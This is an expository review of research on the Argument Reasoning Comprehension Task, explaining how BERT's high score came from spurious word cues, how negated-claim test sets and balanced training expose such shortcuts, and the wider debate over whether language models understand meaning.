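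Gemechu and Reed (2024), in *External Knowledge-Driven Argument Mining*, followed the links between Wikipedia articles. In one of their examples, a speaker in a 2016 presidential debate said that America could build a modern electric grid and that this meant a lot of new economic activity. The structured databases they checked had no path from "electric grid" to "economic activity", but Wikipedia had one through clean energy and innovation. Adding such paths to a network based on BERT raised its average F1 over four datasets from 74 to 80. Paths written by GPT-4 helped less. Of 20 errors they sampled from that version, 14 involved paths that made sense in themselves but were irrelevant to the argument.

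Large language models already learn a lot of background knowledge in training, and giving them more can make them perform worse. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, tested eight models from 2024 on whether tweets were for or against targets such as face masks or Donald Trump, with and without added text about the target from Wikipedia or a web search. The added text lowered accuracy in 46 of the 48 combinations of model, dataset and source, by as much as 18.4 points. The largest open model, Qwen2.5-32B, never lost more than 3.2 points, so stronger models may lose less accuracy. The answers tended to shift towards the stance of the added text, and those shifts produced more errors than corrections. As with the Wikidata lookups, the added text was about the topic in general and was not chosen to fill the gap in a particular tweet's reasoning.

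Jayaweera and colleagues came closer to supplying a missing assumption. They had a model write one commonsense statement for each NLI item, then gave the statement back to the same model in a fresh session and asked for the answer. They tested Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b on two datasets. Adding a statement to every item changed accuracy by between −5 and +1 points. Using only the statements that a third model rated as very helpful raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points over using none.

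That third model was given the correct answer while it was rating, so the larger gain shows what a near-perfect selector could achieve, which isn't yet possible in practice. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its method writes a premise only once the relation between the two statements is known.

Without a selector, a reasonable statement can still mislead. In one item, a woman stands behind a girl and helps her with an experiment. The model wrote that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, and wrongly concluded that the woman was the girl's mother.

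## BERT's 77 per cent and the word cues behind it

In 2019, Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on ARCT's training set, which had only 1,210 arguments with the answers marked. BERT had no database of facts to draw on, but its best run picked the correct warrant for 77.0% of the test items. This was almost six points above the winner of the 2018 competition and about three points below the average human participant. Niven and Kao found the score surprising and looked for an explanation other than argument comprehension. They concluded that it came entirely from spurious cues, which are wording patterns that happen to go with the right answer.

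### How BERT chose a warrant

Niven and Kao gave BERT the two warrants of each item separately. Each input contained the claim, the reason and one warrant, and a small final layer turned BERT's output into a single score. The warrant with the higher score became the program's answer.

Write z₁ for the score with the correct warrant and z₂ for the score with the alternative. The program converts the two scores into a probability that the first warrant is correct:

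exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

This depends only on the difference between z₁ and z₂. Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside BERT and in the final layer to make the probability as high as possible on the training items.

Niven and Kao had already scored warrants separately in their 2018 competition entry. They noted that this prevents a network from learning accidental links between the words of a warrant and its position as the first or second option, which can happen when the network reads both warrants at once. But if a word occurs more often in correct warrants than in wrong ones, the network can still learn to give a higher score to any warrant that contains it.

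BERT's 77.0% came from the best of 20 runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions. The median was 71.2%. Five of the 20 runs failed to train, a known problem when a large network learns from so few examples, and this lowered the median a little. GIST, the 2018 winner, had averaged 71.1% with much less variation, so a typical run of BERT was about as good as GIST, and only the best runs were clearly better.

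The exact figures also can't be reproduced. In *Probing Neural Network Understanding of Natural Language Arguments*, the notes to their published code, Niven and Kao (2019) explain that, because of a bug, the random seed, the number that makes a run repeatable, did not control the order of the training examples. After fixing the bug, they reran everything and got a best score of 77.5% and a median of 69.0%. The conclusions don't change, but the median moved two points by chance, which matters because they later draw conclusions from differences of that size.

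Niven and Kao also mislabel their human baseline, listing 79.8% as the score of "untrained" people. Habernal and colleagues got that figure by averaging all 173 participants, including those with extensive training in reasoning, who averaged 90.9%. Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, correctly give it as the score of the whole group. People without extensive training must have averaged slightly less than 79.8%, so BERT's best run was even closer to their score than Niven and Kao suggest.

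### Counting cues

To find out how much the wording of the warrants gave away, Niven and Kao counted single words and pairs of adjacent words. They defined three measures for a cue k in a dataset of n items:

- Applicability, α, is the number of items in which k occurs in one warrant but not in the other.
- Productivity, π, is the share of those α items in which the warrant containing k is the correct one.
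- Coverage, ξ, is α / n, the share of all items to which the cue applies.

A word that occurs in both warrants, or in neither, can't help anyone choose between them, so such items don't count towards its applicability. With two options per item, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 0.5.

Four items from earlier in this account serve as an example, with "n't" counted as "not". In the Google item and the item about Turkey and NATO, only the correct warrant contains "not". In the item about Christians and the Bible, only the alternative does. In the Miss America item, neither warrant does. The applicability of "not" is therefore 3, its productivity is 2/3 and its coverage is 3/4.

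Someone who always follows the cue, and guesses when it doesn't apply, can expect this accuracy:

ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 1/2 + ξ(π − 1/2)

The second form shows that a cue is very useful only if it has both high coverage and a productivity well above one half. Over all 1,970 items, "not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61. The rule "choose the warrant with 'not' in it" would therefore score about 57% without using the content of the argument.

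The cue is much weaker on the test set, where BERT scored 77%. Its coverage there is higher, at 0.77, but its productivity is only 0.52. It applies to about 342 of the 444 items, and gives the right answer in 178 and the wrong answer in 164. Following the cue where it applies and guessing elsewhere would score about 51.5%, seven items better than guessing throughout. To reach 77% with the same coverage, a single cue would need a productivity of about 0.85.

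So "not" alone can't explain BERT's score, although people often retell the study as if it did. The cue is less useful in the test items than in the rest of the dataset. Subtracting the test items from the total leaves a productivity of about 0.64 for the training and development items together, where the rule would score around 59%. BERT could easily have learned to favour "not" from its training items, but doing so would have raised its test score very little.

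This probably also explains why the 2018 n-gram model beat chance on the development set but not on the test set. Its rule would often have picked the negated warrant, which was correct about half the time on the test set.

Niven and Kao found other words with some predictive value, including "is", "do" and "are". BERT is flexible enough to combine many such weak cues and to weigh a word differently depending on the words around it. For instance, "not" might count in a warrant's favour after "does" and against it before "good". Counts of single words and adjacent pairs show that the warrants contain usable cues, but they would miss most patterns of this kind. To see how far BERT could get with the cues, Niven and Kao had to give it the warrants without the arguments.

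### Taking away the argument

They trained BERT again on three incomplete versions of the items: the two warrants alone, the warrants with the claim, and the warrants with the reason. None of these versions contains a complete argument, so a solver that needs one should do badly. The table gives the best run for each version, with the percentages converted into numbers of test items.

| What BERT saw | Best run | Correct out of 444 |
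|---|---|---|
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 316 |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 325 |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 333 |
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 342 |

The first row is the most damaging. Nobody can work out whether an argument needs "other search engines do not redirect to Google" or "all other search engines redirect to Google" without knowing the argument. Yet BERT, given only such pairs, chose correctly 71.2% of the time, far more often than even the luckiest of 20 random guessers would.

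It is less clear what BERT had found. It got 94 more items right than would be expected from guessing, compared with seven more for the "not" rule. Some of the rest may come from subtler wording habits among the people who wrote the warrants, and some from the plausibility of the warrants. If correct warrants are true more often than wrong ones, a model that had picked up a little knowledge of the world in pre-training could do fairly well by choosing the more believable sentence. That would be a different and more respectable ability than spotting "not", but the model still wouldn't be using the argument.

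Niven and Kao then tried to account for the remaining gap, from 71.2% to 77.0%. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by 3.8 points, and adding the claim raised it by 2.0 points. Together, these gains equal the 5.8-point gap. Niven and Kao concluded that cues account for all of BERT's performance, since each incomplete version can only be solved with cues.

The sum is exact: 316 plus 17 plus 9 is 342. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because all four scores are the best of several runs, which makes the differences between them noisy. Adding the claim gains nine items, about two points, and the median for complete items moved by that much when Niven and Kao fixed their bug.

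Adding the gains also assumes that the claim and the reason help with different items. If the nine items that BERT gained from the claim were all among the 17 it gained from the reason, the two sources together would explain 333 correct answers rather than 342, leaving nine unexplained. The published files include every prediction from every run, so anyone can count the overlap. Without that count, the match between the two totals could easily be a coincidence.

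Better statistics also wouldn't show whether BERT uses the argument when it has one, because the incomplete items only show how well it can do without it. A student who could guess 71% of a multiple-choice exam from the wording of the options might still read the questions when given them, and might get many of the same items right for better reasons. This seems unlikely in BERT's case, because fine-tuning reinforces whatever pattern lowers the error on the training items, and the warrants contained easy patterns. But ruling it out requires a test on which the cues no longer help.

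*NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, a 2019 commentary in The Gradient, compares BERT to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve simple intellectual tasks but was reacting to its handler's involuntary signals. It recommends testing models on incomplete inputs, shuffled words, and items with randomly replaced nouns and verbs before publishing a dataset.

### Negating the claim

For the final experiment, Niven and Kao followed the competition organisers' suggestion and paired every test item with a copy that has the opposite claim. The reason and the two warrants stay the same, but the correct answer switches to the other warrant.

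| | Original item | Negated-claim item |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google | Unchanged |
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| The warrant that other search engines do not redirect to Google | Correct | Wrong |
| The warrant that all of them do | Wrong | Correct |

The new argument is that people can choose not to use Google, but since all other search engines redirect to Google, Google is a harmful monopoly. The Gradient calls the word "redirect" strange and takes it to mean something like using search results that Google provides. The item also works on that reading, because people who used other search engines would still depend on Google.

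Niven and Kao kept the original items alongside the new ones, which doubled the test set from 444 items to 888. Each warrant is now the right answer once and the wrong answer once, so "not" has a productivity of exactly 0.5, as does every other word or phrase in the warrants, including those nobody has checked.

They called this an adversarial dataset. The Gradient objects that "adversarial" normally refers to examples that mislead a model into a wrong answer, whereas these only stop it from using word cues to find the right one. "Negated-claim test set" is a plainer description.

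The construction works only if the original items satisfy the design, and some don't. In the milk item, negating the claim produces the argument that marijuana is a gateway drug because milk isn't one and "milk is not marijuana". This argument is now labelled correct, although its reasons don't support its claim. A careful reader might therefore score lower on the negated items than on the originals. The 173 participants in 2018 saw only the originals, so their 79.8% is not a human score for this test.

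### Why ignoring the claim scores exactly 50%

Balancing the words provably prevents any model that ignores the claim from beating chance on the negated-claim test set, not just models that rely on the few known cues.

Suppose a model scores each warrant from the reason and the warrant alone. Write z(R, W) for the score of the original item's correct warrant and z(R, AW) for the score of its alternative. The model gets the original item right if

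z(R, W) > z(R, AW).

In the negated-claim item, the reason and the two warrants are the same sentences as before. Since the model ignores the claim, it computes the same two scores and makes the same choice. But AW is now the correct answer, so the model gets this item right if

z(R, AW) > z(R, W).

Exactly one of these inequalities is true unless the scores are tied. The model therefore gets one item of each pair right and the other wrong, which makes 444 correct answers out of 888, or 50%. The result is the same if the model breaks a tie the same way both times.

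The proof holds however z works, whether it is a count of "not", a vast network or a complete encyclopaedia of true sentences. It also covers a model that looks only at the warrants, since such a model simply ignores the reason as well. BERT's scores of 71.2% on warrants alone and 75.0% on warrants with reasons would both fall to 50%.

A model that does use the claim can score anything from 0 to 100%. If it gets both items right in *a* of the 444 pairs and both wrong in *b* of them, its accuracy is

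1/2 + (a − b)/888.

A pair with one right answer and one wrong answer doesn't raise the model's score above chance. To score well, the model has to change its choice when the claim changes and get both answers right.

But a model doesn't have to use the reason. In the original Google item, the claim and its correct warrant both contain "not", while in the negated-claim item neither does. A model with the rule "match a negative claim with a negative warrant" would get both right without knowing what Google is. Doubling the test set doesn't weaken such a rule, because negating the claim also switches the correct warrant. If the rule picks the right warrant for an original item, it usually picks the right one for the copy too.

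The test set thus removes every cue in the warrants, alone or combined with the reason, but leaves cues that link the warrants to the claim. Niven and Kao later recognised this themselves, and it complicates the paper's best-known result.

### BERT at chance, and what it had learned from

On the negated-claim test set, BERT's best run scored 53.3% and its median run 50.5%. When Niven and Kao repeated the experiment after fixing the bug, the figures were 53.9% and 50.9%.

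The best score, 53.3%, is about what you would expect from the luckiest of 20 random guessers, so it is no sign of a small remaining ability. By the formula above, it means that BERT got about 29 more pairs entirely right than entirely wrong. Random guessing on 888 items has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which puts the score roughly two standard deviations above chance.

BERT's scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about two points in the repeat. A model that ignored the claim completely would have scored 50% every time, so BERT's choices must have depended on the claim at least a little, in ways that helped about as often as they hurt. Niven and Kao also tested two simpler models, one that ignores word order and one based on an LSTM, and both scored almost exactly 50% in every run.

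The significance of this result depends on the models' training data, but the text of the paper's updated version and the caption of its results table are inconsistent about what that data was. An erratum in the notes to the code resolves the conflict. The models trained on the *original* claims, "augmented with swapped warrants", and only the development and test sets contained negated claims. Niven and Kao explain that swapping the warrants was important for breaking the cues that link claims to warrants.

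It is unclear from the notes whether the correct-answer label moved with the warrants. If it did, each extra training item was the same argument with its options in the other order. A model that scores each warrant separately would see the same item twice, so this would break no cues. If the label stayed in place, each argument appeared twice with the same claim, once with its proper warrant marked as correct and once with the alternative marked as correct. This would destroy any link between claims and warrants, including the one the task is meant to test, and even a perfect reasoner would learn from such data only that either warrant will do.

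The second reading fits the purpose that Niven and Kao give. If it is right, we should expect a score near 50% from any model that learned the task from these examples alone, and such a score is little evidence of what BERT could have learned from consistent examples.

The obvious alternative is to train on negated-claim items as well as test on them. Each warrant in the training set would then be right as often as wrong, depending on the claim, so a model could still learn how claims, reasons and warrants go together. Niven and Kao tried this, and BERT scored above chance. They attributed the improvement to statistics over claims and warrants, like the matching of negatives, and promised the details in a later paper. They may well be right, but the score doesn't establish it, because a model that had begun to follow the arguments would also score above chance.

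### Later models on the negated-claim items

Rodrigues and colleagues re-ran six of the 2018 competition systems on the original data and on the revised data with negated claims. GIST fell from 71.4% to 50.0%, the runner-up from 64.2% to 46.6%, and the third-placed system from 58.3% to 49.8%. Niven and Kao's 2018 entry fell from 62.3% to 55.5%, the highest score of the six on the revised data.

Rodrigues and colleagues describe the new scores as below the random baseline. This is true of five of the six systems if the baseline is 52.7%, the score of the competition organisers' random guesses, but only two systems scored below 50%, the average for guessing on balanced items. Either way, the competition's ranking had mostly measured how well systems picked up cues in the warrants. The organisers' networks had failed in the same way in 2018, when doubling the training set with opposite claims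 reduced them to guessing.

RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT with an improved training procedure, did well on the revised data. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, fine-tuned it on that data, this time with a training set of 2,420 items in which each warrant was the correct answer as often as it was the wrong one. RoBERTa averaged 81.5% on the 888 test items over five runs, with a best run of 83.1%. According to Branco (2021), in *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning with Language Models*, the best published score on these items had been 59.9%, and only two earlier papers had reported a result on them.

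RoBERTa's score of 81.5% would be close to proof that it could follow the arguments if the negated-claim test set had removed every shortcut. Branco and colleagues checked for remaining shortcuts by withholding parts of the items, as Niven and Kao had done with BERT. They reused the settings and random seed of the best run, so the scores below are for single runs.

| What RoBERTa saw | Accuracy |
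|---|---|
| Reason and warrants | 50.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 78.5% |
| Claim, reason and warrants | 83.1% |

The first score is what the proof requires of a model that isn't given the claim. The second score is more troubling, because the task is to choose a link between a reason and a claim, yet RoBERTa lost less than five points without the reason. Another model, which had extra training on a database of everyday causes and effects, lost even less, scoring 79.5% on complete items and 78.2% without the reason.

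Branco and colleagues searched the revised data for the cues responsible, using Niven and Kao's measures, and found none. Every word and word pair in their list for ARCT has a productivity of exactly 0.5. Negating the claims forces the productivity of every word in the warrants to 0.5, whatever links remain between those words and the claim. The search therefore could not have found a cue, though Branco and colleagues take its result as evidence that no simple cues remain. A useful search would have counted combinations, such as a "not" in the claim together with a "not" in one warrant.

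Their list also gives "not" a coverage of 0.38, compared with 0.64 in the original data. Negating a claim leaves both warrants unchanged, so it can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is that the two teams split words differently. The 2021 list includes the fragment "ca", which is left when a program cuts "n't" from "can't", so contractions probably no longer counted as "not".

Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for RoBERTa's score. Branco and colleagues looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both the test items and RoBERTa's training text, and found none for ARCT. The check isn't perfect, because they had to rebuild parts of the training text from other copies, but they did find some overlap for all three of the other datasets they examined.

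They also attacked the trained model with a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. The best run's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.6%. An argument about search engines shouldn't depend on which near-synonym it uses, so the drop suggests that RoBERTa was relying on particular words. The test is harsh, however, because the program searches for whichever replacement does the most harm, and automatic replacements sometimes change the meaning or break the grammar.

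Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, regard trying to remove spurious cues by balancing a dataset as bound to fail, even when it removes every correlation between a single word and the answer. ARCT fits their argument quite well. Negating the claims made each word in the warrants useless as a cue by itself, but a stronger model still got most of its score without the reasons.

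Some of that score may not be spurious. If people were shown the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly, without the reason, and asked which of the two warrants goes with it, most would choose "all other search engines redirect to Google", because that sentence supports the claim on its own. They would be using common sense about monopolies rather than counting negatives, and a score of 78.5% doesn't show which of the two a model is doing.

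## What BERT's failure shows and the dispute over it

Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This could be about one fine-tuned program, which chose between warrants with little regard for the claim, or about the training data, on which BERT could do well by choosing that way. It could also mean that BERT lacked the necessary knowledge before fine-tuning. The experiments provide a good deal of evidence about the program, some about the data and almost none about what BERT knew beforehand.

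### What the experiments support

BERT made little use of the claim. Given only the two warrants, its median run scored 67.5%, less than four points below its median with the whole argument. Niven and Kao also tested models trained on ordinary ARCT data on the negated-claim test set. They report, without giving figures, that every model did worse than random guessing because it had learned patterns peculiar to its training data. A model that ignored the claim would score exactly 50% on the full set of originals and negated copies, so if they scored that set, the claim must have affected some choices, mostly for the worse. If they scored only the negated copies, the result is less surprising, because a model that ignores the claim and gets 77% of the originals right would get 23% of the copies right.

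The medians also weaken the conclusion that cues explain *all* of BERT's score. The median run scored 50.3% with the claim and the warrants and 57.4% with the reason and the warrants, both lower than with the warrants alone. The cues in the warrants were still there, so many of these runs must have failed to train. The gains from adding the reason and the claim fill the gap between 71.2% and 77.0% only in the best runs.

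Niven and Kao still call BERT "a very strong learner". On the items that were easy for it, BERT relied less on "not" than the simpler networks did, and they infer that it had learned when to ignore that word and use subtler cues.

There is decent evidence that the training data caused BERT's failure. BERT scored above 50% on the negated-claim test set after Niven and Kao trained it on negated-claim items, and RoBERTa did far better after similar training. Neither model could have scored above 50% without using the claim, if only to match it with a warrant, so networks like BERT can learn to use a claim when doing so helps them fit the training data.

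BERT's fall to 50% does not establish whether it lacked the knowledge. Niven and Kao thought it unreasonable to expect a high score from a model that nobody had supplied with facts about the world, and they saw the fall as consistent with that intuition. But they never measured what BERT had learned before fine-tuning. A network that had already learned a lot about search engines and monopolies could still have come to rely on word patterns, if those were the easiest way to reduce its errors on 1,210 training items. Measuring its prior knowledge requires a test without fine-tuning.

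### Balancing the cues in another test

Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, ran a cleaner version of the experiment on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. Each COPA item gives a premise and asks which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect. For example, one item asks whether a man broke his toe because he got a hole in his sock or because he dropped a hammer on his foot. COPA has 500 training items and 500 test items.

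COPA contains cues too, though weaker ones than ARCT. RoBERTa scored 59.6% when Kavumba and colleagues trained and tested it on the two options without the premise. The most widespread cue was the word "a", which appeared in only one of the options in 21.2% of training items. That option was correct 57.5% of the time. A model that followed this cue and guessed on the other items would score 51.6%, so RoBERTa must have combined many small cues, as BERT probably did on ARCT.

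To balance the training set, five fluent English speakers wrote a second premise for each item that made the other option correct. In the item about the broken toe, the new premise was "The man hid his feet", which made the hole in his sock the correct answer. The researchers then trained BERT and RoBERTa on either the original or the balanced items.

They tested both models on the original test items. They counted the 190 items that RoBERTa had got right without the premise in all three of its runs as easy, and the other 310 as hard.

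| Model | Training items | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

After ordinary training, BERT scored 12 points higher on the easy items than on the others. Balanced training removed the gap and lowered its overall score by only two points. BERT had used the cues because they were available, but it could do most of the task without them. You would expect this if the training data had caused much of the trouble on ARCT.

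The balanced set is twice as large as the original, which may explain much of the gain on hard items. When Kavumba and colleagues trained BERT on only half of the balanced set, it scored 72.8% on the hard items, less than a point above its score after ordinary training. They also didn't test the models on mirrored pairs, so no model had to change its answer when the premise changed, as models must when the claim changes in the negated-claim test set.

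RoBERTa started with a smaller gap than BERT and ended with a higher score. Kavumba and colleagues say in their summary that RoBERTa doesn't appear to rely on cues. That is too generous, because its six-point gap after ordinary training was statistically significant and vanished after balancing.

They also tried BERT with no COPA training at all, using the part of it that judges whether one sentence plausibly follows another. The smaller version scored 66.4% and the larger one 65.0%. BERT had therefore picked up something about causes and effects before fine-tuning, but perhaps nothing deep, since a 2011 method by Gordon and colleagues that counts how often words occur together scored 65.4%.

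Kavumba and colleagues suggest two reasons why BERT coped with balanced COPA but failed on negated ARCT. ARCT may be harder, since word association helps a lot on COPA, and BERT may be insensitive to negation, which is often the only difference between ARCT's opposing claims. Both reasons are plausible, but a simpler explanation is that Niven and Kao may have trained BERT on items that contradicted one another, whereas the mirrored COPA items had new premises and consistent answers. RoBERTa, which scored 81.5% on ARCT, was also trained on consistent items, so the quality of the training data may explain much of the contrast.

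### Are the negated items fair?

A low score on the negated items counts against a model only if a careful reader would do well on them. A careful reader might not, because the workers who built ARCT kept only reasons that supported the original claim on their own. In a negated item, the task is to choose the warrant that makes such a reason support the opposite claim.

Sometimes this works, as in an example from Rodrigues and colleagues. The reason for making language classes mandatory in college is that the job market rewards foreign language skills. The alternative warrant is that this doesn't apply to every job and might not be important to some industries. Together they make a decent case against mandatory classes if you join them with "but since" instead of "and since". Niven and Kao also use "but since" when they write out the argument for an opposite claim. Joining them with "but"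 means granting the reason and then overriding it, so the reason no longer supports the claim, and the supposed warrant is closer to one of Toulmin's rebuttals. A reader can still pick the right sentence, but does so by asking which one defeats the reason.

In other items, negating the claim makes the reason unnecessary. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) reprints one whose claim is that Christians have created a harmful atmosphere for gays. The reason is that the commenter finds it preposterous that being born or living a life could be a sin, and the warrant is "being gay is considered a sin". In the negated version, the claim is that Christians have *not* created a harmful atmosphere, and the warrant is "being gay isn't considered a sin". This warrant supports the new claim without the reason. Such items may partly explain why RoBERTa lost less than five points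 when the reasons were removed from its input.

Some labels look wrong even before the claims are negated. Rodrigues and colleagues quote an argument that Teach For America, an education charity, has failed to raise the status of teachers, because it is expensive and has high turnover by design. They report that the warrant labelled correct is that the charity "still enjoys a good reputation", which if anything suggests the opposite. If they copied the label correctly, negating the claim creates a second mislabelled item, and a careful reader would be marked wrong on both.

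ARCT's construction offered partial protection. Workers judged each alternative warrant together with the opposite claim, although the cut-off was lenient. In the last step, they confirmed that only one of the two warrants fitted the *original* claim. Habernal and colleagues do not describe a check that the original warrant fails to fit the opposite claim.

A human score would settle how much this matters, but neither Niven and Kao nor Rodrigues and colleagues gave the negated items to people.

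The closest comparison comes from COPA. Kavumba and colleagues gave 100 original and 100 balanced items to three workers each. The majority answer was right for all the original items and 97 of the balanced ones, but agreement between workers (kappa) fell from 0.97 to 0.80. One tricky premise was "I received someone's package in the mail". The correct result is a trip to the post office, but a hasty reader may miss the word "someone's". The writers of the balanced premises were trying to make the new answer right, whereas ARCT's negated items reuse reasons that workers had selected because they favoured the other side. People would therefore probably lose more than three points on ARCT's negated items.

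Unfair items can't explain a score of 50%, though. A solver that got 80% of the originals right would have to get 80% of the negated copies *wrong* to average 50%. RoBERTa's best run scored 83.1% overall, so it must have got about two-thirds of the copies right even if it made no mistakes on the originals. Most of the labels therefore follow some pattern a model can learn. The unfair items matter more for strong models, because nobody knows what score a perfect reader would get.

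### Clever Hans and the octopus

Benjamin Heinzerling, who compared BERT to the horse Clever Hans in The Gradient, concluded from the episode that researchers should assume any model with a high score has learned nothing useful until somebody proves otherwise. He wanted them to describe a score on a new dataset as performance on that dataset, and to make claims about the underlying skill only after checking for shortcuts. He also wanted them to report how often a model keeps its answer when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning.

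This is a sensible way to treat a surprising score, but it only decides who has to provide the evidence. A model that uses cues may also be able to do the task without them. Clever Hans presumably couldn't do arithmetic without his handler's signals, but BERT's performance on COPA fell very little when the cues were removed from its training data. Heinzerling acknowledged this possibility as a co-author of Kavumba's paper, which is titled "When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans Can Be Clever."

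Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite Niven and Kao's result as a case in which a model only appeared to reason. They argue more broadly that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given.

Bender and Koller's argument depends on their definition of meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Such intentions concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't provide enough information to learn the pairs.

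Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands. Once it can predict their messages well, it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but it doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't help when the other islander is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

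The octopus argument doesn't cover models fine-tuned on ARCT, so BERT's failure on the task doesn't support it and RoBERTa's later success doesn't refute it. Bender and Koller exempt models trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, because the answers in those datasets specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. ARCT's answers do this too, by marking which sentence links a reason with a claim.

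Their definition also allows a system to do well on language tasks without understanding anything. They accept that if models trained only on text learned to translate accurately, that would show translation doesn't require understanding. The same would apply to choosing warrants. Even an octopus with no experience of being dry might learn to choose them from enough messages about umbrellas.

Later replies mostly dispute what should count as meaning. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) grants that a text-only model could not recognise a real bear, but holds that it could in principle master language as a person does. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), whether a model can grasp meaning depends on whether meaning is only reference (the link from words to things) or also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense (roughly, the way a word presents the thing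 it refers to). A language model could have sense without reference.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation closely aligns the numerical representations one model learns from text with those a separate model learns from images. Text therefore carries a good deal of information about how the world is arranged. This weakens the claim that the octopus is completely cut off from the world, although someone with access to the images still has to find the transformation.

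### Old failures and new models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, counts Niven and Kao's paper among several that rightly showed that early successes were overstated. But he objects that researchers keep citing such failures as evidence of the limits of language models in general after better models have appeared. In 2017, for example, Jia and Liang inserted distracting sentences into a reading comprehension test, and a leading system's score fell from 81 to 39. XLNet, a 2019 model, fell only from 89 to 69 on the same material, yet in 2020 a prominent paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

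Researchers kept studying BERT long after newer models were available. In Bowman's sample of ten papers analysing pre-trained models at a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On a Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a successor from 2020 with a very similar design, scored 96%. Winograd items can also contain cues to the answer, so the 96% may overstate DeBERTa's ability. Even so, BERT's score was a very poor guide to what such networks could do.

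Bowman also found researchers applying Bender and Koller's argument too broadly. One paper cited it for the claim that large fine-tuned models exploit biased patterns, which is much closer to what Niven and Kao found. Another cited it to motivate a new training technique that still used only text, though the argument, if correct, would apply to that technique too. Bowman thinks the argument is sound under some definitions of meaning but that it yields no predictions about tasks carried out entirely in language. Bender and Koller did, however, expect the octopus to give itself away eventually, which is a prediction about long-run behaviour.

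Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether much better ones exist and whether someone designed the test to trick it. The model that failed on ARCT was BERT, a 2018 network fine-tuned on a small dataset whose labels may have been inconsistent, and RoBERTa had far surpassed it by 2021. Bowman worries mainly about datasets made up of questions that a particular model got wrong, because that model is bound to score zero on them. Niven and Kao's test avoids this problem. They negated the claim of every test item, whether or not BERT had got it right, so the test can still be used to compare later models fairly with BERT.

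Current chatbots usually take such tests without fine-tuning, so they can't learn ARCT's cues the way BERT did, from 1,210 labelled items in which "not" often marks the right answer. They can have other weaknesses. In 2025, for example, Nguyen and Kim found a drift towards the stance of added background text.

Researchers still use the original ARCT items, as Feng and Bikakis did in 2026. BERT's best run, given only the warrants, scored slightly higher than their NLI model did with both the warrants and the reasons. Testing the NLI model on the negated copies of these items would show whether its choices change with the claim.

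## Testing language models without training them on the task

BERT learned ARCT's word cues from the training set. In a zero-shot test, the model has not been trained on the task, so cues learned that way cannot explain a high score.

Other shortcuts remain possible, because a model can have a preference that happens to suit the test. The n-gram model of 2018 was not trained on ARCT items either, but its ratings of the warrants' wording still beat chance on the development set. A preference for sentences that sound true could help in the same way. The negated-claim test set removes the benefit of any such preference, since each warrant is right once and wrong once. The most informative result would therefore be a high score on that set from a model with no ARCT training.

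### Scoring a whole argument by its probability

The language models of 2018 and 2019 could estimate how probable a piece of text was, but they didn't follow instructions, so researchers couldn't ask them which warrant was right. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tested nine models by using their probability estimates as scores. They joined the reason, one warrant and the claim into a single sentence, did the same with the other warrant, and took the higher-scoring sentence as the model's answer.

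For a sentence of n words, w₁ to wₙ, the score is the average log probability per word:

Score = [log P(w₁ | context) + … + log P(wₙ | context)] / n

GPT and GPT-2 process text from left to right, so the context of a word is the words before it. For BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, the context is all the other words in the sentence, with the word itself hidden. Dividing by n keeps a longer sentence from scoring lower just because it has more words.

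The Google item illustrates what this measures. Both versions of the sentence have 22 words. The log probabilities below are made-up values for a model that reads from left to right.

| Part of the sentence | Words | With the correct warrant | With the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, plus "and since" | 9 | −30 | −30 |
| Warrant | 7 | −28 | −26 |
| Claim | 6 | −14 | −15 |
| Total | 22 | −72 | −71 |
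| Average per word | | −3.27 | −3.23 |

In this example, the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly is more probable after the correct warrant, as it should be. But the model still scores the alternative higher, because "all other search engines redirect to Google" is more natural English. The score adds how well the warrant follows the reason to how well the claim follows both, and only the second part involves the claim.

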